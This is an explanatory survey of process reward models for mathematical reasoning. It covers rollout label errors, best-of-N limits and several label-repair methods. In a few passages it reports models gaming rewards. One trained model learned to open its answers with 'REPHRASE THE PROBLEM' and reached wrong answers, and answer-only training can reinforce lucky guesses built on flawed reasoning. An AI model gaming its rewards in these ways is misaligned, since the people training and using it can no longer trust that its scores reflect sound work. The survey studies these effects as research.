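False-negative labels probably explain this, as Li and colleagues suggested for a similar result, although Zhang and colleagues' experiment didn't test the explanation directly. Suppose 70% of the steps are valid, each rollout succeeds 40% of the time from a valid step and 5% of the time from an invalid one, and the rollouts are independent. With eight rollouts per step, the labels would be wrong this often:

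| Successes required | Valid steps marked incorrect | Invalid steps marked correct | All labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 34% | 11% |
| 2 | 11% | 6% | 9% |
| 4 | 59% | less than 0.1% | 42% |
| 8 | 99.9% | almost 0% | 70% |

Requiring two successes instead of one makes little difference, because the drop in false positives roughly balances the rise in false negatives. Requiring more than two mainly rejects valid steps. The success rates are invented, but the measured F1 scores follow a similar pattern, staying level at first and then falling.

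False-negative labels did more harm in this experiment because Zhang and colleagues deleted every step after the first one labelled incorrect. If 59% of valid steps were labelled incorrect, the first such label in a sound solution would come at about the second step on average, and the model would never train on the steps after it.

The rollout-trained model was too strict on hard problems. Even with the most lenient rule, the version trained on 3 million samples accepted only 28.0% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions. Raising the threshold would probably lower that share further. The lenient rule produces false positives, but it still seems to do less damage than the stricter ones.

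### Whether false positives limit best-of-N

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that accepting flawed reasoning does more harm than rejecting sound reasoning. Its main baseline is the 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues released. On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement, this model accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but also 69.3% of the incorrect ones.

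They trace this bias partly to an imbalance in the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the step labels are positive, even though most of the solutions end in a wrong answer. People made these labels, so false positives from rollouts aren't the only possible reason a reward model accepts too many steps.

Their argument about best-of-N uses a reward model that only says yes or no. Let π be the share of sampled solutions that are sound, *t* the share of sound solutions that the model accepts, and *f* the share of flawed solutions that it accepts. With enough samples, the model will almost certainly accept at least one. If it chooses at random among those it accepts, the chance that its choice is sound approaches

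π*t*/(π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

If 40% of solutions are sound and a reward model accepts 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones, then 0.36/(0.36 + 0.18), or 67%, of the accepted solutions are sound. More samples can't raise this limit, because they add sound and flawed solutions in the same proportion.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that false positives impose a limit below 100% even if the model accepts every sound solution. They also prove that false negatives only slow progress towards 100%. The second result assumes that the model accepts no flawed solutions at all. Without that assumption, false negatives lower the limit too:

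| Change to the example | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | 67% |
| Twice as many flawed solutions accepted | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Half as many sound solutions accepted | 45% | 30% | 50% |

For a given share of sound solutions, the limit depends only on the ratio *t*/*f*, so halving *t* lowers it as much as doubling *f*. But equal changes in percentage points have different effects. In the original example, raising *f* by ten points lowers the limit to 60%, while reducing *t* by ten points lowers it to 64%.

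The formula also depends on what counts as a good choice. Here it means a sound solution, but an ordinary best-of-N test counts any correct final answer. Suppose 40% of solutions are sound, 20% are flawed but have a correct answer, and 40% have a wrong answer. A model accepts 90% of the sound solutions, 60% of the flawed correct-answer solutions and 10% of the wrong-answer solutions. In the limit, its choice is sound 69% of the time and has the correct answer 92% of the time. If the model becomes a better step checker and accepts only 10% of the flawed correct-answer solutions, its choice is sound 86% of the time, but its best-of-N score falls from 92% to 90%.

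Real reward models usually give graded scores, and best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score, so with many samples the outcome depends on which solutions score near the top. More sampling would still help if a model scored many flawed solutions above 0.5 but gave scores near 1 only to sound ones. If a few flawed solutions get the top scores, though, more sampling could make the choice worse. The share of flawed solutions above a fixed cutoff doesn't determine which will happen.

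To reduce false positives, Agrawal and colleagues developed a training method called PRISM. It compares two possible next steps after the same partial solution and trains the model to score the correct one higher. If the correct step has score *r*⁺ and the incorrect one *r*⁻, the loss is

−log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Only the difference matters, so the loss falls as the correct step pulls ahead.

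PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. Agrawal and colleagues increased the total to about 220,000 by taking later steps from a solution and using them as incorrect choices for an earlier point. For example, writing down the roots of a quadratic equation before simplifying it would count as incorrect because it comes too early. The added pairs may teach the model to reject skipped steps rather than false ones. Training starts with pairs the model can already tell apart easily and moves on to harder ones.

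On PRMBench, PRISM reduced the share of incorrect steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but it also reduced the share of correct steps accepted from 95.4% to 87.3%. If 40% of solutions are sound, putting these rates into the formula raises the limit from about 48% to 55%. The limit would have reached 57% if PRISM had still accepted 95.4% of correct steps. This is only an illustration, because PRMBench measures steps and the formula applies to whole solutions.

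The results on ProcessBench are less encouraging. On OlympiadBench, the final PRISM model located 58.5% of the errors, up from 54.6%, but accepted 72.6% of the sound solutions, down from 85.5%. Its F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench and hardly changed on GSM8K and MATH.

PRISM improved answer accuracy in best-of-N and in searches that use the reward model at each step. In these experiments, Agrawal and colleagues added up the scores of solutions with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. This differs from choosing a single accepted solution, so the gains don't directly test the formula. The researchers also used PRISM's scores as the reward when training a small language model. Accuracy on GSM8K was 42.5%, compared with 31.2% when training used the baseline reward model, but PRISM did slightly worse than the baseline on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.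 These tests count only final answers, so they don't measure whether PRISM led to fewer correct answers reached through flawed steps.

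## Repairs to rollout labels and what they leave uncorrected

PRISM changes how a reward model learns from its labels. Other repairs change the labels themselves or avoid rollouts. Several remove many wrong labels, but they are weakest where a flawed step leads to the right answer and nothing in the text corrects the flaw.

### Keeping only the labels that a judge confirms

Zhang and colleagues label every solution twice, once with hard labels from rollouts and once with their 72-billion-parameter judge model. They then apply what they call *consensus filtering*, keeping a solution in the training set only if both methods put the first error at the same step or neither finds one.

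The filter targets both kinds of label error. It removes a solution if all eight rollouts fail from a valid step in a hard problem but the judge accepts the step. It also removes a solution if one rollout reaches the correct answer by luck from a flawed step that the judge rejects. The filter doesn't correct any labels, so the training set loses these solutions.

| Training labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 |
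|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, hard labels | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Filtered, hard labels | about 350,000 | 46.3 |
| Rollouts, hard labels | 3 million | 40.2 |
| Filtered, hard labels | 1.5 million | 66.5 |
| Rollouts, soft labels | 3 million | 40.2 |
| Filtered, soft labels | 1.5 million | 49.3 |

On the smaller set, the filter kept about 40% of the solutions and raised F1 by 6.2 points. But the judge's labels did just as well without the rollouts. The filter reduced the amount of training data but required labelling everything twice.

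The gain on the larger set is much bigger, at 26.3 points with hard labels. Zhang and colleagues compare this result with unfiltered rollout labels, so it isn't clear how much the judge alone would have achieved at that size. The trained model scores higher than the judge, which gets 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted to find the errors, so the model probably did more than learn to copy the judge's verdicts.

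Soft labels gained only 9.1 points. The filter uses hard labels to decide whether the two methods agree. If two of eight rollouts succeed from a valid step and the judge accepts it, both methods label the step correct, but its soft label is 0.25. Zhang and colleagues argue that such low values on correct steps make it harder for the reward model to distinguish them from incorrect ones.

The filter can't remove a false-positive label when both methods make the same mistake, and the judge makes many. On Omni-MATH, it correctly located the error in only 36.6% of the flawed solutions, though it accepted 90.9% of the sound ones. The flawed solutions include some with wrong final answers, and where the judge failed to locate the error, it may sometimes have flagged the wrong step rather than found no error.

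Here is how such mistakes survive. Take 100 sound and 100 flawed solutions, all with correct answers, and suppose that the flaws hardly hinder the completer:

- Rollouts find no error in 80 of the sound solutions and 80 of the flawed ones.
- The judge finds no error in 95 of the sound solutions and 60 of the flawed ones.
- If the two methods err independently, the filter keeps 76 sound and 48 flawed solutions as error-free.

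Of the solutions that the filter keeps as error-free, 39% are flawed. The judge alone would give the same share, 60 out of 155. Rollouts that pass sound and flawed solutions at the same rate shrink the set without lowering the flawed share. If the judge and the rollouts tend to miss the same flaws, that share rises to as much as 44%.

Rollouts and the judge may well miss the same flaws. In the earlier polynomial problem, rollouts from the unproved guess reach 17, and a judge that focuses on the calculations finds no errors in them. The released models that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered data still missed over 40% of the errors in solutions with correct answers.

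### Discarding rollouts that repair the step

Xie and colleagues address one source of false positives, the completer's ability to correct a mistake. They use a language model to check each successful rollout for a later passage that explicitly corrects the step under test. If it finds one, they count the rollout as a failure for that step.

In the earlier example with 17 × 6 = 112, the two rollouts that rechecked the product would now count as failures, which changes the hard label from 1 to 0. The repair also suits a step in one of the paper's examples, which claims that 481 is prime. Since 481 = 13 × 37, a completer that needs the prime factors usually has to retract the claim to get the right answer. A reward model trained on ordinary rollout labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100, and one trained on the revised labels scored it 42.6.

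The revised labels are more accurate, but about three in ten are still wrong when checked against the human labels in PRM800K. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with the human labels rose for all seven completers, from between 61.0% and 66.5% to between 66.7% and 69.3%. A 14-billion-parameter judge raised the best result to 71.0%.

The repair can't detect the error of cancelling the sixes in 16/64, because the cancellation gives the correct value, 1/4, and rollouts from that step can succeed without retracting it. When no rollout contains a correction, every success counts and the label stays at 1. The same happens with errors that cancel out and with unproved claims that happen to be true.

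The method's formula works that way, but its prompt also requires the judge to accept a step only if it is "logically sound and mathematically valid". A judge able to detect that the cancellation treats digits as factors could reject it on those grounds. That rejection would depend on the judge's own ability at arithmetic, as in consensus filtering, and the rollouts would contribute nothing. The judge that Xie and colleagues used for their training set has 7 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as the one in consensus filtering.

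### Retraining on the model's own corrections

Xie and colleagues then use the reward model to revise the labels further:

1. Train a reward model on the labels that remain after the judge's corrections.
2. Score every training step with it.
3. Where the score differs from the label by more than a threshold, replace the label with the score.
4. Train again on the revised labels, and repeat with a smaller threshold.

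The thresholds for the three rounds are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the first round, a flawed step with a label of 1 and a score of 0.35 gets the new label 0.35. If the score is 0.9, the label stays at 1 because the score is close to the label. This works for wrong labels that don't fit the rest of the training data. If the same kind of flawed step nearly always has a positive label, the reward model learns to score it highly, and retraining reinforces the error.

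The rule treats a large disagreement as a sign that the label, rather than the model, is wrong. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that few wrong labels remain after the judge's corrections. That claim seems inconsistent with an error rate of about 30% on PRM800K, although the training set also includes easier problems, where the labels may be better.

ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 with ordinary rollout labels to 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after retraining. The 44.3 may be too low, since the accuracies listed beside it imply an F1 of about 47. In that case, the judge's corrections would account for more of the gain and retraining for less. In best-of-8 tests on solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.7% after the corrections and 75.9% after retraining, about the same as majority voting at 75.8%.

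On OlympiadBench, retraining raised the share of errors the model located in flawed solutions from 22.5% to 35.8%, but the share of sound solutions it accepted fell slightly, from 61.2% to 60.5%. Acceptance of sound solutions improved noticeably only on Omni-MATH, from 55.7% to 61.9%, even though retraining was supposed to help mainly with false-negative labels, which should make the model accept more sound solutions.

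The paper's example of a corrected false negative also contains an error. The step converts 212 in base 3 to 23, and its score rises from 40.3 with ordinary rollout labels to 89.1 after retraining. The printed step has 2 × 3² + 1 × 3¹ + 1 = 18 + 3 + 2, which is false because the left side is 22, although 23 is the right value. This may only be a typing slip in the paper, but a strict step checker should reject the step as printed.

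### Adjusting for the completer's ability

SCAN, the method from Ding and colleagues, tries to tell flawed steps from hard questions by comparing the success rate from a step with the completer's success rate on the whole question. If *c* is the share of successful rollouts from the step and *s* the share of right answers when the completer starts from scratch, the new label is

min(*c*/*s*, 1).

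If the completer solves a question half the time, a step with four successes in eight rollouts gets a label of 1 instead of 0.5, because the step hasn't made the completer's task any harder.

SCAN applies this formula only near the located error. It runs eight rollouts from each step in turn until it reaches a step from which all eight fail. That step gets a 0, the two steps before it get the rescaled label, and all earlier steps get a 1. The two steps get the rescaled label because rollouts often place an error slightly too late.

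Suppose the completer solves a question 80% of the time, and a wrong-answer solution to it goes wrong in step 3:

| Step | Successful rollouts | Hard label | Soft label | SCAN label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 (the true first error) | 2 of 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hard labels mark the original mistake as correct. SCAN gives it a low label without lowering the labels of the valid steps before it. If the mistake were in step 2, it would keep its label of 1 because it would be too far from step 5. Dividing by the completer's solve rate can also raise a flawed step's label. If the completer solves a question half the time and repairs a mistake half the time, the mistake gets a label of 1 even within the two-step range.

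SCAN leaves a larger gap in the correct-answer solutions it accepts without rollouts, because it never rescales their labels. Ding and colleagues list undetected errors in these solutions as a limitation and say that labels made purely from rollouts are not enough to judge the reasoning process.

### How much SCAN improves

The paper's headline gain on ProcessBench is 39.2 points, from an F1 of 19.9 to 59.1. In its results table, 19.9 is the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model that Ding and colleagues started from, prompted to act as a critic. (Another table gives 17.3 for the same model.) Because the baseline is not a reward model trained on unrepaired labels, the 39.2 points include everything the model gained from becoming a trained reward model, and they can't be compared with the gains from consensus filtering or from Xie and colleagues' corrections.

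An experiment that combined rollouts with a judge, QwQ-32B, gives a fairer comparison. With 100,000 training samples, SCAN's changes raised F1 from 52.5 to 60.8. Best-of-8 accuracy rose by 1.3 points.

Ding and colleagues also measured wrong labels on ProcessBench, which has human labels. SCAN cut the share of noisy samples from 56.2% to 19.1% with a Llama completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% with a Qwen completer. Some of this drop probably comes from leaving out questions the completer rarely solves, which removes bad labels without correcting them.

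The next table compares the repaired models. All have about 7 billion parameters, but their training sets differ in size and problems, so small differences in their results mean little.

| Training labels | Samples | Overall F1 | OlympiadBench errors located (%) | Error-free OlympiadBench solutions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollouts (Xie and colleagues) | 128,000 | 30.4 | 12.6 | 60.1 |
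| After judge corrections and retraining | 128,000 | 57.4 | 35.8 | 60.5 |
| SCAN, larger version | 197,000 | 59.1 | 44.2 | 47.8 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 35.7 | 87.3 |
| Consensus filtering, released model | 1.5 million | 73.5 | 55.7 | 85.5 |

SCAN and the method from Xie and colleagues match or slightly exceed human labels on overall F1. On olympiad problems, they locate at least as many errors as human labels do but reject far more sound solutions. SCAN rejects about half of the sound solutions. Labels confirmed by a large judge have less of this problem. Both smaller-scale repairs therefore seem to leave false negatives on hard problems, even though each includes a step meant to reduce them.

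The kind of error matters too. Ding and colleagues tested a SCAN model on 60 flawed ProcessBench solutions, sorted equally into three kinds of error. It was right on 15 of 20 calculation errors, 10 of 20 conceptual errors and 9 of 20 logical errors, which include unjustified steps. With 20 cases per group the differences are uncertain, but they are in the expected direction. Rollouts can detect a calculation error because it usually changes the answer, while an unjustified step often doesn't.

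### Planting errors in checked chains

Another approach is to write flawed solutions on purpose, so that the position of the error is known in advance. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, do this with logic puzzles:

1. They generate a chain of deductions from rule templates, and a symbolic prover confirms that each step follows.
2. They plant an error in one step, for example by reading "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B".
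3. They recompute the later steps as if the planted conclusion were true.
4. They check that the planted step really is invalid.
5. A language model translates the correct and the faulty chain into ordinary sentences about the same people and facts.

The planted step and everything after it get negative labels. These labels don't depend on the final answer, so a flawed chain can keep them even if it ends correctly. In one example, the facts imply that a baker called Monkey Buns either enjoys baking and makes animal-shaped pastries, or does neither. The valid chain establishes that he makes the pastries before concluding that he enjoys baking, while the faulty chain reaches the same conclusion without establishing anything about the pastries. Both chains end with the correct statement that he never took over the family bakery, so a final-answer check would pass both, and rollouts might too.

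The check in step 4 limits the number of such cases. For most kinds of error, Chi and Wang discard the example if the prover can still derive the planted conclusion from the earlier steps. This guarantees that the step is wrong, but it also removes steps like the one in 16/64, where an invalid rule gives a conclusion that a valid argument could also reach. The check doesn't apply to structural errors, such as using an implication backwards or skipping a premise, which make up about 21% of the 20,000 training examples. These include 1,185 redundant steps, which repeat an earlier deduction. Redundant steps are useless but valid, so their negative labels are false negatives if the label is supposed to mean validity.

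Little of what the model learns from these puzzles transfers to mathematics. The ProcessBench F1 of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 4.1 without this training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with all 20,000. The highest of these scores is still below the 28.9 that Zhang and colleagues got from the Math-Shepherd data, although their model had specialised in mathematics from the start. The planted errors include no arithmetic slips or geometric misconceptions, and Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the errors models make in open-ended reasoning.

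On logic tests, using this reward model to choose among eight solutions raised the Llama model's average score from 0.528 to 0.591. The seven majority-vote scores in the paper's table average 0.609, which is higher, but the paper lists their average as 0.574 and says the reward model beats majority voting. For the Qwen model, the reward model's lead over majority voting (0.615 against 0.540) is consistent with the individual scores.

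### Learning the weakest step from final answers

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) drops both rollouts and step labels. The training data are whole solutions, each marked only by whether its final answer is right. The idea is that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong.

The reward model gives each prefix of a solution a probability *p*ₜ of containing an error. The method combines these into one probability for the whole solution,

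*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ,

where each weight *w*ₜ is proportional to exp(*p*ₜ/α), and the weights add up to 1. Training then pushes *p* towards 1 if the final answer is wrong and towards 0 if it is right.

The number α sets how heavily the formula weights the worst prefixes. For prefix probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the formula gives 0.72 with α = 0.5, compared with 0.48 for a plain average and 0.9 for the maximum. When Jia and colleagues tried the maximum, which expresses the weakest-link idea most directly, the model soon learned to evaluate only the complete solution and gave every earlier prefix the same meaningless score. The formula's softer weights let every prefix affect the result.

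The model can locate errors because steps recur across solutions. A valid opening appears in solutions with both right and wrong answers, and the solutions with right answers lower its error probability. A mistake that appears mostly in solutions with wrong answers keeps a high error probability. Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, the training loss is minimized when every prefix gets its true label, assuming that error-free prefixes don't occur overwhelmingly in flawed solutions.

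The proof also needs the label on each whole solution to be true, and a final-answer check doesn't guarantee that. A flawed solution with a correct answer is labelled error-free, so training pushes the error probability of every one of its steps towards 0. The method therefore still relies fully on outcomes, and in one respect more directly than rollouts do, because it samples no new continuations that could fail. The model can still learn from other solutions that a type of step is flawed if it usually leads to wrong answers. It would count cancelling the 6s in 16/64 as an error if it also saw this fail on 16/65, but it would treat an unproved guess that is nearly always true as valid reasoning.

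Jia and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd solutions without the rollout labels. They report that their method finds errors and selects answers better than earlier reward models trained only on outcomes. This makes it easier to identify the steps that lead to wrong answers, but it doesn't solve the problem of flawed steps in solutions that reach the correct answer.

### Training without answers or step labels

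In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) take the training signal from a language model's probabilities, without using final answers or step labels. They write a solution with a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself, then compute the probability of those signs under the language model.

Suppose the model gives a plus sign after the three steps of a solution the probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5:

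| Supposed first error | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.135 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.135 |

Step 2 is the most plausible place for the first error. The method scores several solutions in one long text, so the marked solutions at the beginning serve as examples for the later ones. The score can become very high when every solution is marked with the same error position, regardless of where the real errors are, so Gadetsky and colleagues added a correction. They then train a reward model, built on the same language model, to propose positions that score well. Once trained, it evaluates each solution separately.

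On ProcessBench, this method was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding the first error than scoring each solution separately with the language model's probabilities. In best-of-8 tests, it performed comparably to reward models trained on human step labels. As a reward for reinforcement learning, it was harder to exploit than a reward model trained on true labels, though some exploitation remained.

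The labels are made without checking final answers, but outcomes still affect the data. The training solutions come from PRM800K, whose creators selected convincing solutions with wrong answers. The language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, was not trained on step labels, but final answers may have influenced it during its earlier training.

Gadetsky and colleagues describe their score as a form of language model judging, and it has the same weakness as a judge. If the model rates an invalid step as plausible, the score marks a different step as the first error or marks none. Scoring solutions together can make the verdicts more consistent, but adds no outside mathematical knowledge.

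### Which flawed steps each repair can catch

The table shows whether each repair works for each way an invalid step can lead to the right answer. The entries are inferred from how each method works, not from separate tests of each case. "Judge" means the repair succeeds only if a language model detects the flaw. "Elsewhere" means it succeeds only if similar steps lead to wrong answers often enough in other training examples.

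| Repair | Final answers used | Error that the text later corrects | Invalid rule, cancelling errors or stray false claim | Unproved claim that is true | Recalled or guessed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus filtering | Yes | Judge | Judge | Judge | Judge |
| Discarding rollouts that repair the step | Yes | Yes, if the correction is explicit | Judge | Judge | Judge |
| Retraining on revised labels | Yes | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere |
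| SCAN | Yes | Partly, in wrong-answer solutions | No | No | No |
| Planted errors | No | If it resembles a planted error | Some, such as reversed implications | Some, such as missing premises | No |
| Weakest step from final answers | Yes | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere |
| Language model probabilities | Only in the choice of solutions | Judge | Judge | Judge | Judge |

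## Whether a step label should mean a valid step or a likely success

Most methods for repairing rollout labels treat a positive label on a flawed step as a mistake. This is right if the label should show whether the step is valid. But some researchers want the label to show how likely the solution is to end in the right answer, and many positive labels on flawed steps are accurate by that standard.

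### Two readings of the same number

Zhang et al. (from the Qwen team) and Xie et al. hold that correctness is a property of the step itself, so a label that changes with the completer measures the wrong thing. Zhang et al. call a model that predicts future success a "value model", a term from reinforcement learning, and reserve "process reward model" for one that judges the current step.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, take the opposite view. They argue that step rewards should help a model reach right answers, and that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to get there. They reward a step for its *progress*:

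progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, also define a step's quality as the chance that the final answer is correct given everything written so far. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains reward models to predict the final score from every point in a response. He notes that this prediction reflects the expected outcome rather than the quality of the text so far, and that it depends on which model writes the rest.

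So the two camps largely agree on what rollouts measure. They disagree about whether a step label should measure it.

### A useless step and an invalid one

Suppose a model has to write a fraction in lowest terms and succeeds 80% of the time when it starts from the problem alone. The table shows four possible first steps, with invented success rates.

| First step | Valid? | Chance of success afterwards | Progress (points) |
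|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the question about 16/64 | Yes | 80% | 0 |
| Divide the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16 | Yes | 99% | +19 |
| Cancel the sixes in 16/64 | No | 99% | +19 |
| Cancel the sixes in 16/65 | No | 5% | −75 |

A step that just restates the question is valid but useless. If the model solves the problem 80% of the time from that step, the step scores 100% when labels measure validity, 80% when they measure the chance of success, and zero when they measure progress, meaning the change in that chance.

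In one experiment, Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step partly by another model's chance of success after it, instead of by the change in that chance. The model they were training learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, it restated the question, wrote down the right formula and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. Rewarding every valid step would also encourage this kind of restatement, which is one reason to label neutral steps separately, as PRM800K does.

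Progress labels give the invalid cancellation of the 6s in 16/64 the same score as the proper division, so only a validity label distinguishes them. A model trained on progress labels across many fractions would probably drop the cancelling rule, but it would keep an unproved guess that is nearly always right.

### Picking an answer

When the task is to choose among finished solutions and only the final answer counts, step labels should estimate the chance of success. A false-positive label on a solution that reaches the correct answer through flawed steps then does no harm in itself, as the best-of-N results suggested. It does harm only if it teaches the reward model to prefer solutions with wrong answers.

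What matters here is how accurate the estimate is, and soft labels from a few rollouts are noisy. Li and colleagues, who also did the study of VisualPRM400K, therefore train a model called BetaPRM on the counts of successes instead of the success share. It predicts a range of plausible success rates, described by a mean μ and a concentration κ. The standard deviation of that range is

√(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

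If a step's score is the mean μ of a Beta distribution with concentration κ, the standard deviation at μ = 0.8 is 0.2 when κ = 3 and 0.05 when κ = 63. Two steps can therefore have the same score but very different reliability.

With four base models, BetaPRM raised average best-of-16 accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard reward model trained on the same rollouts. Some of the gain may come from the selection rule, which penalizes solutions with many uncertain steps. In a test of finding steps that people had marked as wrong, the overall F1 changed by −0.6 to +1.2 points.

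That second result makes sense because the added number concerns the estimate of success, not the step's validity. If all 16 rollouts succeed after the model cancels the sixes in 16/64, BetaPRM should learn to give that step a high score with high reliability.

### Guiding a search

A search uses step labels to choose which partial solutions to extend. A false-positive label, especially a hard one, can waste computation on a solution that the model will rarely complete correctly. If the flawed step does make the right answer likely, extending it does no harm to a search judged only by its final answers.

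Setlur and colleagues use *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions and tries several next steps from each. In one of their examples, a step from a promising position lowers the chance of success by 5 points, while a step from a poorer position raises it by 20. Ranking by the chance of success keeps the first step and abandons the poorer position. They add a weighted progress term to the chance of success so that the search also explores positions that are improving.

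They measure progress with a separate completer, which they call the *prover*. A very weak prover fails after almost every step and a very strong one succeeds after almost every step, so neither can tell steps apart. One way to adjust the strength is to let the model make *K* attempts and count a success if any of them works, which is also the rule for a hard label from *K* rollouts. A hard label that looks like a false positive to Xie and colleagues is, on this reading, a fair sample of how often a stronger prover succeeds. The table shows why the prover can be too strong, with *q* as the chance that one attempt succeeds:

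| Attempts | Success after step A (*q* = 0.1) | Success after step B (*q* = 0.3) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| 4 | 34% | 76% | 42 |
| 32 | 97% | almost 100% | 3 |

In experiments on a 2-billion-parameter model, four attempts worked better than two or 32. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a 9-billion-parameter prover was more useful than using the larger model as its own prover. Xie and colleagues regard a label's dependence on the completer as a defect, while Setlur and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune.

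Their search was over 8% more accurate on MATH than using an outcome reward model to choose among complete solutions, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. Both results are based on correct final answers, so they support using progress to guide search but are not evidence that the steps were valid.

Reliability estimates can save computation too. Li and colleagues stop sampling when one solution is reliably ahead, and otherwise restart another promising solution from a low-scoring or uncertain step. Compared with always sampling 16 solutions, this method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and slightly raised accuracy on all four tests.

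### Rewarding a model in training

A false positive does more harm in training, because the reward makes the flawed step more likely in future solutions. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its training data. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit, and the question is how many weighings it takes to find it. The model first weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Those sides wouldn't balance even if every coin were genuine, so its deductions from that weighing are invalid, but its answer of two weighings is correct and gets full reward.

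Setlur and colleagues also trained a model with rewards for both progress and correct final answers. Accuracy was over 6% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the model needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. They again measured only final answers, so we don't know whether the reasoning improved.

Whether rewarding final answers alone improves reasoning is disputed. Let *p* be the share of a model's solutions that are sound, *a* the chance that a sound solution has the right answer, and *b* the chance that a flawed one does. The average reward is

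*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Training can raise the rate of correct final answers by making sound solutions more common or by making flawed solutions more likely to end in a correct answer. Ye and colleagues worry about the second possibility. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that training favours the first.

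Their argument concerns GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of solutions to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Its *advantage* for each solution is the reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation σ. For large groups, the average advantages are

sound solutions: (1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*)/σ

flawed solutions: −*p*(*a* − *b*)/σ.

If *a* is greater than *b*, sound solutions get a positive advantage on average and flawed ones a negative advantage. Wen and colleagues conclude that training then raises the share of sound solutions. They acknowledge that *a* may not always be greater than *b*, and that training could then reinforce flawed reasoning.

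Even when *a* does exceed *b*, the conclusion needs a further assumption about what training can change. Suppose a model tries to write a proof half the time and guesses the other half:

- Half of the proof attempts produce a sound solution, and the rest end in a wrong answer.
- The guesses are right 90% of the time, but their reasoning is never sound.

Here *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.6, so the condition holds. But the average reward is 0.5 for a proof attempt and 0.9 for a guess. If training changes the model's choice of approach more easily than its skill at proofs, it will guess more often and sound solutions will become rarer. The average advantage of flawed solutions is negative only because of those with wrong answers, and a lucky guess gets the same positive advantage as a sound proof.

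### Who judged the reasoning

Wen and colleagues also tested their claim on real models, with a measure they call *CoT-Pass@K*. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) It is a stricter version of pass@K (the same measure as pass@N) that requires one sample to have both the right answer and correct reasoning. If *D* of *G* samples qualify, the estimate for a problem is

1 − C(*G* − *D*, *K*)/C(*G*, *K*),

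where C(*n*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* items from *n*.

The measure addresses a puzzle about answer-only training. A trained model does better than its base model with one sample, but the base model often catches up on pass@K when *K* is large. Some researchers concluded that training only makes solutions the base model could already produce more likely. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the base model's success at large *K* to flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

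They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on final answers, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K. The 2025 problems came out after the base model's training data ended, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the results there. On MATH and another competition set, AMC23, the effect was less clear because the base model also soon produced sound solutions. On Minerva Math, which has many physics problems, training didn't improve performance.

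The judge, a reasoning model with eight billion parameters, checked every solution several times. Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules, which required at least one favourable verdict, a majority, or all of them. They also checked by hand some of the judge's verdicts on the hardest problems. Repeating the checks reduces random mistakes but doesn't remove errors that the judge makes every time.

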